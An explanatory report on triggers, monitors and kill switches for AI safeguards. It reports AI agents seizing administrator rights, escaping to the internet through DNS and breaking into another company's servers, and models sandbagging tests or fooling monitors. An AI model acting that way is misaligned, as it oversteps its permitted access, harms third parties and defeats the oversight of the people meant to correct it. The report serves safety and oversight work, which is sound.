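The paper's two basic examples use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. A sensitivity of 0.5 fits the weaker example, in which testers have a just under 10 per cent chance of still not having noticed the crossing when the system reaches 10. When they do notice, the system is on average 1.5 units past the threshold. Tests four times as sensitive cut that average to 0.5.

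Results are much worse if good tests run out shortly after the threshold. Bova and colleagues reduce test sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the resources to write tests for more dangerous abilities. The weaker testers then have a 40 per cent chance of missing the crossing, and the stronger ones about 10 per cent. If the threshold itself lies beyond the point where the good tests stop, both miss it more than 80 per cent of the time. So a developer needs sensitive tests for abilities somewhat beyond its threshold, and must write them before any model can pass them.

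The formula makes strong assumptions. It uses a single scale, which cannot represent dangers that come from several abilities in combination, as real ones often do. It also assumes there are no false positives, so a detection settles the matter, whereas real developers can dispute whether a result is genuine. Bova and colleagues list "motivated reasoning" among the barriers to good testing, meaning that staff dismiss early warnings as false positives and then work to justify the dismissal, especially under a tight deadline.

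The formula also assumes that the system does not hide its abilities. A system that recognises a test and deliberately does badly lowers the sensitivity, and Bova and colleagues expect this problem to be worst at the higher levels of danger. If hiding reduced k from 0.5 to 0.1, the testers would not have a 50% chance of noticing until the overshoot reached 6.9, which would take about three and a half years at the same rate of growth. The testers might also mistake the drop in detections for a sign that systems were becoming safer.

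Nobody knows what k is for real tests. Bova and colleagues could not infer it from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. The figures in months and years are therefore illustrations, but they give a rough idea of what a buffer involves.

Suppose that real danger begins at level 5, and that a developer wants a 90 per cent chance that the trigger fires before a model gets there. With k at 0.5, the developer has to set the trigger 4.6 units lower, at 0.4, which in practice means the safeguard is always on. If activating the safeguard takes six months, capability grows by another unit in that time, so the trigger would have to be set below the bottom of the scale. With k at 2, the developer can set the trigger at about 3.8, or 2.8 if it allows for the six months, and keeping the safeguard dormant until then makes sense. The case for dormant safeguards thus depends heavily on sensitive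 tests.

Faster progress shortens the lag in months, because systems reach the more demanding tests sooner, but it does not change how far past the threshold a system is when testers notice. If capability grew by 4 units a year instead of 2, testers would have an even chance of noticing after four months, but the overshoot would be the same, so a short lag does not show that they noticed in time.

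### How often to test

Developers test at intervals, so a system can cross a threshold the day after a test. The table assumes a capability that doubles every four months. The added delay is the average wait for the next test, which is half the interval.

| Interval between tests | Growth between tests | Average added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.5 months |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 3 months |
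| 12 months | 8-fold | 6 months |

At this pace, a model that was comfortably below the threshold at one annual test could be several times past it at the next. But testing more often has limited value if the tests are poor. In Bova and colleagues' model, repeating a test on a system that has not changed yields nothing new. With k at 0.5, growth of 2 units a year and a scale with no upper end, the average lag would be twelve months even with continuous testing. Moving from annual to quarterly tests would shorten the lag by four and a half months, while making annual tests four times as sensitive would shorten it by nine. With tests that sensitive, the interval matters more, because the average lag would be three months with continuous testing and nine with annual testing.

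Anthropic made a similar trade-off in October 2024, when it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It had found that the shorter deadline led teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. Under the three-month schedule, set by its first policy, it had finished one round three days late, according to its update log (Anthropic, 2026). The revised policy also required a new assessment whenever effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, had grown fourfold. Tying tests to growth as well as to the calendar is sensible, since overshoot comes from growth. Whether the longer interval was worthwhile depends on how much the tests improved, which Anthropic has not quantified.

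The same revision dropped the sixfold scaling buffer that the first policy had called for between the tested model and the threshold. Anthropic found that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish such a buffer, and it concluded that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say precisely how large the buffer should be.

### Two activations on suspicion

Two developers have activated stronger safeguards before establishing that a model had crossed the threshold.

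Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 makes it harder to misuse a model for catastrophic harm, particularly with chemical or biological weapons, and harder to steal the model's weights. Anthropic published its plans in October 2024, when its teams were already building the safeguards. These included filters that check requests and answers in real time, and slower monitoring that looks for misuse afterwards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company's most recent model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but that the company had prepared for models that might. Anthropic activated the safeguards on 22 May 2025 for its new model, Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 standard.

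Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, and called activating the safeguards "precautionary and provisional". One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how the company distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one that it was treating as if it had. The distinction hardly mattered to users of Opus 4, because the safeguards were on in both cases. It mattered more for other companies and governments, because Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade them to act too. Anthropic concedes that its uncertainty gave it a weak case.

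More than seven months passed between the published plans and the activation, which gives some idea of how much time early building saves. If Anthropic had started building only when it became suspicious of Opus 4, it would have had to hold the model back or release it without the safeguards. If it had waited for proof, the safeguards might still have been off in February 2026, nine months after the activation, when Anthropic described its evidence on biological risk as ambiguous.

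OpenAI's activation concerned cyber capability. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, its unreleased flagship model, had reached the level it calls Critical. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI had paused internal work with Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. It began a limited release two days later, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

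OpenAI therefore restricted the model 25 days before it decided that the model had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic had its safeguards ready when it released Opus 4, while the work OpenAI paused in August must have been running under weaker controls until then. The Hugging Face intrusion also began during internal testing. A company that checks a trigger only before releasing a model misses the period when its own staff are already using it.

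In both cases the company acted because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. This reverses the burden of proof and removes much of the lag that Bova and colleagues describe, because the developer no longer has to detect a dangerous ability before acting. But Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous ability completely. If he is right, once models are good enough to pass the easy tests, this kind of trigger will fire for every strong model and stay on.

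Activating ASL-3 safeguards on weak evidence is tolerable, since Anthropic reports that it could run them at reasonable cost. A promise to stop developing models is much harder to keep on such weak evidence.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, makes delay depend on competitors. It acknowledges that the previous version required the company to bring its own risks down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did.

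Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. The February text defines such a model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

Anthropic will delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor only adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay.

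Neither commitment covers a close race against a competitor with poor safeguards, which is probably when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A test of the model's abilities can no longer trigger a pause by itself, because the company must also have good evidence about its rivals.

Anthropic argues that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the paused company would lose its ability to do frontier safety research. This is plausible if the others would continue regardless, but weaker if a visible pause would lead some of them to follow, as Anthropic once hoped its thresholds would. The company writes that no such situation had yet arisen, but that it seemed likely enough to prepare for.

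Critics object less to the reasoning than to the change itself. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the earlier promise was clearly unconditional, and that the company could have written a conditional one from the start if it had meant to. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it has broken its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any laboratory's promises. Anyone who had counted on the pause as a dormant safeguard lost it before it was needed, because the company it was meant to restrain withdrew it.

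In April Anthropic softened the change a little by stating that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in July 2026, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where neither commitment applies. This statement of intent has no threshold, so outsiders cannot tell when Anthropic has failed to honour it.

Anthropic also redefined the threshold for a highly capable model twice in under five months. In April it specified that AI must double the rate of overall capabilities progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not count. In July it decided that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July definition is reasonably intended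 to catch the start of runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could be doing a large share of the research without crossing the threshold, as long as other factors were slowing progress.

Anthropic stopped relying on a trigger for a related safeguard. Under its earlier policy, once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research work, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but found this increasingly difficult to establish with confidence. It did not need to settle the question before acting, because it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. When a safeguard takes as little effort as a report, making it routine is an easy way to avoid uncertainty over whether a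 trigger has been met.

### Triggers based on behaviour

A developer can also monitor how its systems behave. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven kinds of behaviour that might precede a loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and drifting from intended behaviour. It grades the evidence on a scale with five warning levels above normal operation.

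| Level | What observers find |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the seven behaviours |
| 1 | The behaviours appear only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that form a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
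| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, correction ineffective, harm on a large scale |

Behaviour is a more conclusive trigger than a test score, because a system that breaks out of its environment has shown that it can. But the evidence comes later, after the system has already done something wrong.

For the OpenAI agents, the scale's warning would have been mildest when there was most time to act. On 26 June the agents clearly acquired resources without permission when they gained administrator rights. Because this happened during an evaluation, the scale would have put it at level 1, or perhaps level 2. Little more than two weeks later, they had run code on another company's production servers, a measurable harm that belongs to level 4 if meeting one criterion is enough.

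The think tank's researchers give a different account of level 4 in an interview, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026). Ritika Verma says the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. By that standard the July intrusion was at level 3, because OpenAI and Hugging Face regained control. A company that had tied a shutdown to level 4 could have used the published material to justify either shutting down or not.

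Part of the difficulty is that the scale measures how widespread a problem is as well as how serious. This suits the gradual loss of control that the Institute for Security and Technology considers most likely, in which small failures accumulate across many systems, but is much less suited to a fast incident at a single company. The institute meant the levels mainly to help policymakers judge when to intervene and left specific countermeasures to later publications, so the scale is not yet a full trigger.

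A behavioural trigger can also be too broad. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill from September 2025, would count a system that behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope as part of a loss-of-control scenario. Read literally, that wording covers many ordinary malfunctions. A shutdown rule that used it would fire so often that people would soon stop obeying it.

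### Whether incidents work as warning shots

People who are content to leave safeguards dormant sometimes expect a "warning shot", an incident serious enough to alarm everyone but short of a catastrophe. Relying on one works only if people recognise the incident as a warning and then act on it.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, considers what triggers a cautious person would have written in 2020. It suggests that one would have been an AI system that deceives people or pretends to share their aims. The post argues that models have since done such things or come close, so companies should pause now, as they would have promised to in 2020.

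Someone writing triggers in 2020 might have chosen bad ones. Deception in an artificial experiment is less alarming once researchers understand how they provoked it, and some thresholds should be relaxed. Anthropic relaxed one in October 2024, when it decided that the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously, at the level it had first set, did not require ASL-3. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company relaxed a threshold because it learned something or because it grew used to the danger. This is easiest to tell when the company explains the change well before any model reaches the threshold.

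Incidents in real use have not been much more persuasive. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, another of the think tank's researchers, says in the interview that people often dismiss them as "glitches". At OpenAI, staff understood the alert of 27 June and let the run continue. The company expanded its monitoring and paused some of its training only after the agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, and the attack was public.

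One intrusion is weak evidence for a general rule, and Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 is evidence against it, because Anthropic acted on test results rather than after a disaster. But Anthropic had already built those safeguards and was able to run them. The June alert required stopping a run in progress, which is more disruptive.

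## Deciding to activate when there is little warning

Someone who receives an alarm rarely knows whether the threat is real, and the threat can grow while they find out. The cost-loss model from weather forecasting is a simple way to work out how much evidence justifies acting.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a fruit grower hears that there may be frost tonight. Heating the orchard costs the same whether or not frost comes, and frost would destroy an unheated crop. The grower should heat the orchard if the probability of frost multiplied by the value of the crop is greater than the cost of heating.

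AI safeguards need one more term, because activation may avert only part of the harm. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, H the harm it would do if nobody acted, e the share of that harm that activation averts, and K the cost of activating. Activation is worthwhile when

p × e × H > K.

If K is 1, H is 100 and e is 0.9, the break-even probability is 1 in 90, or about 1.1 per cent. Responders should then activate the safeguard even if they are 98 per cent sure that the alarm is false, because an unnecessary activation causes a loss of 1, while ignoring a real threat allows a loss of 90 that activation would have prevented.

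K covers all the drawbacks of activation, including lost computing time, delayed research and the annoyance of colleagues whose work stops. The person deciding may not bear the harm, however. OpenAI would have borne the burden of stopping its evaluations in July, but Hugging Face suffered much of the damage when they continued. If a company counts only a tenth of the harm as its own, its break-even probability rises from 1.1 to 11 per cent, so it will wait for much stronger evidence than outsiders would want.

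The rule is less useful for the worst outcomes. If H is a million and K is still 1, responders should act on any probability above about 1 in 900,000, and nobody can estimate probabilities that small. In practice, almost any alarm would justify activation, which is an argument for leaving the safeguard on.

### What waiting costs

Responders can also leave the safeguard off while they investigate. Suppose that the investigation always settles whether the threat is real, but that the share of harm they can avert falls from e0 to e1 in the meantime. Suppose also that activating late is still worthwhile. Acting now is better than waiting when

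p × (e0 − e1) × H > (1 − p) × K.

The left side is the extra harm that early action averts, which matters only if the threat is real. The right side is the loss from an unnecessary activation, which waiting avoids if the alarm is false. If the threat is real, responders incur K whether they act early or wait, so K doesn't affect the choice in that case.

With K at 1, H at 100, e0 at 0.9 and e1 at 0.3, acting now is better when 60 × p is greater than 1 − p. The break-even probability is 1 in 61, or about 1.6 per cent. The table shows how this probability changes if waiting does less damage.

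| Share of harm averted after waiting (e1) | Extra harm from waiting if the threat is real | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 0.6 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 0.3 | 60 | 1.6% |

A short warning therefore favours acting on weak evidence only if early action averts much more harm than late action. It may not if even immediate activation would come too late. If acting at once would avert only 5 per cent of the harm and acting later would avert none, the break-even probability is 20 per cent. A safeguard that takes effect faster averts more of the harm, so responders can justify using it on weaker evidence.

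The formula overstates the value of waiting because it assumes that the investigation always succeeds. If the investigation has an even chance of settling the question, and responders leave the safeguard off when it doesn't, the break-even probability under the original numbers falls from 1.6 to 1.3 per cent.

On 27 June, the agents at OpenAI were about two weeks from reaching Hugging Face's systems, so a day's investigation would have done little harm. Under the model, the staff weren't wrong to investigate first. But once they understood what the agents were doing, they had much less to gain from letting the run continue. They still could not know that the agents would attack another company, but their evidence justified far more than a 1 or 2 per cent suspicion.

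### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if real threats are rare. Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is a real threat, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of real threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless cases. Among a million cases, 100 are real threats, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless cases. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1 per cent, are correct.

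That is just below the break-even probability of 1.1 per cent, so on these numbers it isn't quite worth responding to every alarm at a cost of 1 each. Responding to all 10,098 alarms would cost 10,098 and avert 8,910 of harm. A drastic shutdown, at 20 each time, would cost about 202,000 for the same benefit. A brief pause, at 0.1 each time, would cost about 1,010, so it would be well worth using on every alarm, provided that staff followed it with stronger measures when the threat proved real.

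A pause also makes waiting much less dangerous. If it stops the threat from growing, staff can investigate and still have a chance to prevent most of the harm, and they accept the disruption of a full shutdown only after confirming the threat. This works only if the pause covers everything that could do harm. Many of OpenAI's agents stopped running on 12 July, but the rest went on attacking Hugging Face until the next day.

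Activation must also be easy to undo. OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running sessions that can pause the model's work and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a tool that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. These options let operators match the response to the strength of the evidence.

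Further checks can raise the share of alarms that are correct before anyone is interrupted. If a second monitor with the same error rates reviewed all 10,098 alarms, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's, it would pass on about 98 real cases and 100 harmless ones, so about half of the remaining alarms would be correct. OpenAI uses a layered system of this kind, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes first look for patterns in a model's internal activity, and reviewer models then read its reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can then examine the full transcript and decide whether a human should intervene. Layered checks probably help less in practice than the calculation suggests, because unusual but harmless work could trigger false alarms at several layers.

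The reliability of an alarm depends as much on the context as on the monitor. If 1 case in 100 were real instead of 1 in 10,000, half of the original monitor's alarms would be right without any second check. Agents doing hacking tasks on a network from which others have already escaped should be given a higher starting probability of being a real case than an agent formatting a spreadsheet. An organisation that uses the same alarm threshold for both will respond too slowly to the first or too often to the second.

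Real monitors may miss far more than 1 per cent of threats. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running ten trials of each. Axios reports that 20 of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials and that the monitoring caught only eight every time. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the results do not show what share of ordinary misbehaviour the monitoring would miss. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how often its monitoring misses misbehaviour in open-ended real use. Until developers can measure this, the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

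### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI adopted a procedure in which it asks staff to act before they are sure. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern, and the most severe alerts page responders at any hour. Paged teams then have 30 minutes to "conclusively determine" that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

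Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) whenever they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, OpenAI extended the rule to all tool use by Astra. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

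Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause. The alert on 27 June was accurate, and the rule would have helped that day only if staff understood "false positive" to mean that the activity was within bounds, not just that it was familiar from hacking tests.

Whether responders should wait half an hour before pausing depends on how fast the threat moves. Suppose a pause does 0.1 units of harm, the threat would do 100, and a half-hour delay lowers the share of the threat's harm averted by 2 percentage points. Pausing immediately is then better only if the chance that the alarm is real is above about 4.8 per cent. If agents moved so fast that the delay lowered the share by 20 percentage points, the break-even probability would be about 0.5 per cent, and responders should pause immediately even if only 1 alarm in 100 were real.

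OpenAI wrote the rule for its chain-of-thought monitor, but the alert at 12:03 on 19 July came from an infrastructure monitoring tool. If the rule had covered that alert and OpenAI had met both of its 30-minute targets, staff would have paused the activity by 13:03 unless they had ruled out a threat. They actually began to stop the runs at 17:37.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded July activity through its expanded monitoring. According to Business Today, the system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The agents first reached the internet on 8 July, about 76 hours before Hugging Face's systems first returned internal information, so OpenAI may have counted from a later escape. Either way, taking half an hour to decide would have left plenty of time. But the same doubts about hindsight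 and false alarms apply to the replay as to OpenAI's earlier claim for its monitor.

### A late stop in September

A new case for the monitor arose on 20 September, during a training run in which an agent had to identify the writer of a blog post without using the live internet. The agent found that it could send messages out through DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used this to reach an outside chatbot. It asked the chatbot for the capital of France and got the right answer. It then sent 18 more questions, 14 with clues from its task and four about ways to search the web or get further access, according to *Durum ciddi* on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber.

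The agent received its first outside reply at 09:50. The monitor promptly raised a top-priority alert at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05, but the run continued until 12:34, two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this run, as its published scope suggests, staff should have paused it about two hours earlier unless they had ruled out a threat. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic stop failed to trigger, so staff had to end the run by hand.

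Business Today describes the same alert as a chance for the team to investigate while training was still under way. That helps only if the investigation leads to a timely stop. This agent failed at its task and the known harm was small, but a faster or more destructive agent could have done a great deal of harm in that time.

OpenAI's later review also found problems with detection. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* that agents had reached outside services in other cases, and that the monitor had not given all of these cases the expected severity. Some alerts were accurate, but when an agent did not obtain the information it sought, the people or systems interpreting the alert concluded that it had not got out. The 30-minute rule offers little protection against that mistake, because a responder who makes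 it will be confident that there is no need to pause.

OpenAI revised its intervention procedures. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, because the incident had exposed a gap in its network controls. Training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, with the models cut off from the internet, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* from the Russian news site The Insider. A pause on that scale is far more disruptive than interrupting one run, so it needs much stronger evidence than a single alarm.

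### Automatic or human activation

In November, OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the models checks whether the job still has permission before producing more output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, attributes the delay to a cache that handles the large number of permission checks. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

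The activation delay also includes the time needed to decide. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something has ordered the stop. If the September responders spent most of their two and a half hours deciding, a faster switch would have saved little time. But a monitor can order the stop itself, and if one had done so in September, it could have ended the agent's activity within a minute of the 10:02 alert.

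An automatic stop works even when no one is awake, and it isn't delayed by reluctance to interrupt an expensive run. On-call staff may hesitate because colleagues immediately notice a needless interruption but don't see the damage that a good stop prevented. The 30-minute rule gives staff some protection, since they can cite it instead of defending their own judgement.

People also get tired of false alarms. In the earlier example, spending half an hour on each of the monitor's 10,098 alarms would take about 5,000 hours, nearly three years of full-time work for one person, to find 99 real threats. That person might reasonably start to expect each new alarm to be false. If responders wrongly dismissed a third of the real alarms, a monitor that detects 99 per cent of threats would in effect catch only 66 per cent. Automatic pauses avoid this failure, but researchers whose jobs keep stopping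 may press for a higher threshold or an exemption, which could weaken the safeguard just as much.

Automation also makes it easier to stop a lot of harmless work at once. A faulty update to a monitor could halt hundreds of jobs before anyone understood why. An outsider or an agent that learned what triggers a stop might cause false stops in the hope that staff would loosen the rules. A person can sometimes spot such a pattern, but only if they have time to look.

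When a named responder leaves a run going, that person clearly made the decision. With an automatic stop, most of the responsibility moves to whoever chose the threshold and authorised the system to act. They can make that choice calmly, and others can review it before an emergency. But someone still has to answer for individual mistakes, and especially for restarting a job after a stop. Otherwise the company could blame the software for false stops and the on-call staff for missed ones.

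As part of its planned automation, OpenAI is developing a way to terminate evaluations if the people it has paged do not respond within a short period. That would help if everyone were asleep, but in September someone acknowledged the alert within three minutes. If acknowledging an alert counted as responding, the automation would not have stopped the run. A stricter version would pause the job after 30 minutes unless a responder had cleared the alarm, so the job would pause even if staff were present but undecided.

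OpenAI also has a more ambitious goal, which Axios quotes as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Anthropic has focused more on testing whether its monitors can detect sabotage, although its system can also delay risky actions and alert people. Automatic shutdown depends on accurate detection, so Anthropic's results are a reason for caution about relying on automatic shutdown alone.

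An automatic pause followed by human review makes sense for a single research job, because a false stop does little harm and a person can soon correct it. Halting a company's entire frontier research, or a service on which customers depend, is much more disruptive and should normally require a human decision. A company could still automate a broad stop for an extreme case, but the trigger would have to require several independent signs of danger. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have led to stops. Outsiders would need such figures to judge whether OpenAI has set its thresholds sensibly.

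### When nobody knows who is attacking

In a national emergency, officials may know that an attack is real but not what caused it. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, explored this problem in four exercises that began in spring 2025, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports what the players did.

Each exercise lasted two hours and had between 11 and 14 players, with 50 players across all the exercises. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council, which advises the president, and a facilitator acted as the national security adviser.

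In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

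During the first half, the players' preferred responses depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war that called for an assertive response, including steps to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China to help lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly prepare to confront China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

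The cost-loss rule has to change here, because responding to the wrong cause can itself do harm. Suppose that acting against one suspect averts 80 units of harm if the suspicion is right and causes 60 if it is wrong. Isolating data centres averts 30 whoever is responsible and causes 1. Acting against the suspect is better only if officials are more than about 64 per cent sure that the suspicion is right. They can act on much weaker evidence if the action would help whatever the cause.

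The players looked for actions of this kind, which they called "no-regret" responses. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They could start on all of these before identifying the attacker. Uncertainty about further attacks also made them more willing to take aggressive or disruptive preventive action. The rule would suggest the same, because waiting is more dangerous when another attack may be coming.

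In all four exercises, however, players doubted that the United States could shut down such systems on a wide scale, and they wanted to know how to switch off only the riskiest. This would require the government to know where those systems were and to coordinate with the companies that ran them, some of which were abroad. Some players thought the switches would have to be built into the hardware, in case the attackers had already taken over the software. Players also asked for better estimates of the damage that emergency measures would do to society. Without these estimates, they had no good value for K and could not tell how much evidence a shutdown required.

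Smith and colleagues designed the exercises to discover what information, abilities and plans officials would want, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly a real government would act. The players faced no real losses, and the scenario moved forward a week whatever they decided. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the available responses between exercises, and analysts drew the findings from notes of the discussions. The evidence that officials prefer targeted shutdowns is stronger because the preference appeared in all four groups, though every group was responding to much the same scenario.

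## Whether an unused safeguard works when it is called on

A dormant safeguard can fail without anyone noticing, just as a spare tyre can lie flat in the boot for years until a driver needs it. The players in RAND's exercises doubted that the United States could shut down dangerous AI systems on a wide scale, and even a tool built for that purpose might have stopped working long before the emergency.

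*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of engineering lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, distinguishes two kinds of dangerous fault. The equipment reports some faults itself, and staff can often repair these within a few hours. Others stay hidden until the next test or emergency.

### How often to test an idle safeguard

A proof test is a periodic test that reveals faults in a safeguard that is normally idle. Suppose that hidden faults arise at a steady rate of λ a year, and that staff test the safeguard every T years and immediately repair any fault they find. A fault may arise early or late in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. The safeguard is therefore broken for a share of the time equal to about

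λ × T / 2.

If emergencies come at random times, this is also the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that a standby safeguard fails when needed. With 0.1 faults a year, the probability is 5 per cent with annual tests and about 0.4 per cent with monthly tests. The approximation holds only for small values. For tests ten years apart, it gives 50 per cent, but the exact figure is 37 per cent.

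The *Partial Proof Testing Example* from Britain's Health and Safety Executive includes the formula and restricts it to safeguards needed no more than about once a year. Emergencies should also be much rarer than tests, so that a test usually finds a fault before the safeguard is needed. A tool for halting all of a company's AI research would probably qualify, but a monitor that raises alarms every day would not.

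Many tests reveal only some of the faults. HSE gives the example of a valve that must close in an emergency, with invented fault rates totalling 0.016 a year. Staff can test it fully only when the plant shuts down, once every four years, which leaves a 3.2 per cent chance that it will fail when needed. Moving the valve part of the way every three months reveals some faults sooner and cuts that chance to 1.5 per cent. Even if staff did this every hour, the chance would fall only to 1.4 per cent, because the other faults would still go unnoticed until the full test. Similarly, if a company regularly checks whether its monitor can page staff but never stops a real job, faults in stopping jobs can go unnoticed.

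Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption that tests reveal every hidden fault "overly optimistic" for many applications. Engineers often cannot disturb a working plant to check whether its protection responds, and doing so can be dangerous.

A good test record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a component with about 0.018 faults a year, which would pass 56 annual tests on average before it failed one. An organisation with a single shutdown tool cannot wait that long to learn the tool's fault rate. AI software changes so often that last year's tests may be poor evidence of how well this year's version works.

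### Why a second copy helps less than expected

An organisation could install a duplicate safeguard. If each copy is broken 5 per cent of the time, the copies fail independently, and staff test both on the same day, both will be broken 0.33 per cent of the time. This is higher than the 0.25 per cent found by multiplying the two probabilities, because both copies are most likely to be broken shortly before the next test. Lundteigen and Rausand give the formula as (λ × T)² / 3, where λ is the failure rate of each copy and T is the time between tests.

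Faults that disable both copies at once make much more difference. A power cut could do this, or a bad software update. Lundteigen and Rausand treat such faults as if they belonged to one extra component on which both copies depend. If β is the share of faults that disable both, the chance that both are broken is about

((1 − β) × λ × T)² / 3 + β × λ × T / 2.

If each safeguard in a pair develops 0.1 faults a year and is tested annually, and 10 per cent of faults are shared (β), the pair fails about 0.8 per cent of the time when called on. Independent faults contribute 0.27 percentage points of this and shared faults contribute 0.5.

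| Share of faults that disable both copies | Chance that both are broken |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 100% | 5% |

Staff can reduce the effect of shared faults by testing the two copies six months apart and checking the second as soon as they find a fault in the first. This lowers the 0.8 per cent to about 0.4 per cent without extra routine tests. Using two different designs would also help, because they would share fewer faults. Two AI monitors built on the same model, for example, may well miss the same things.

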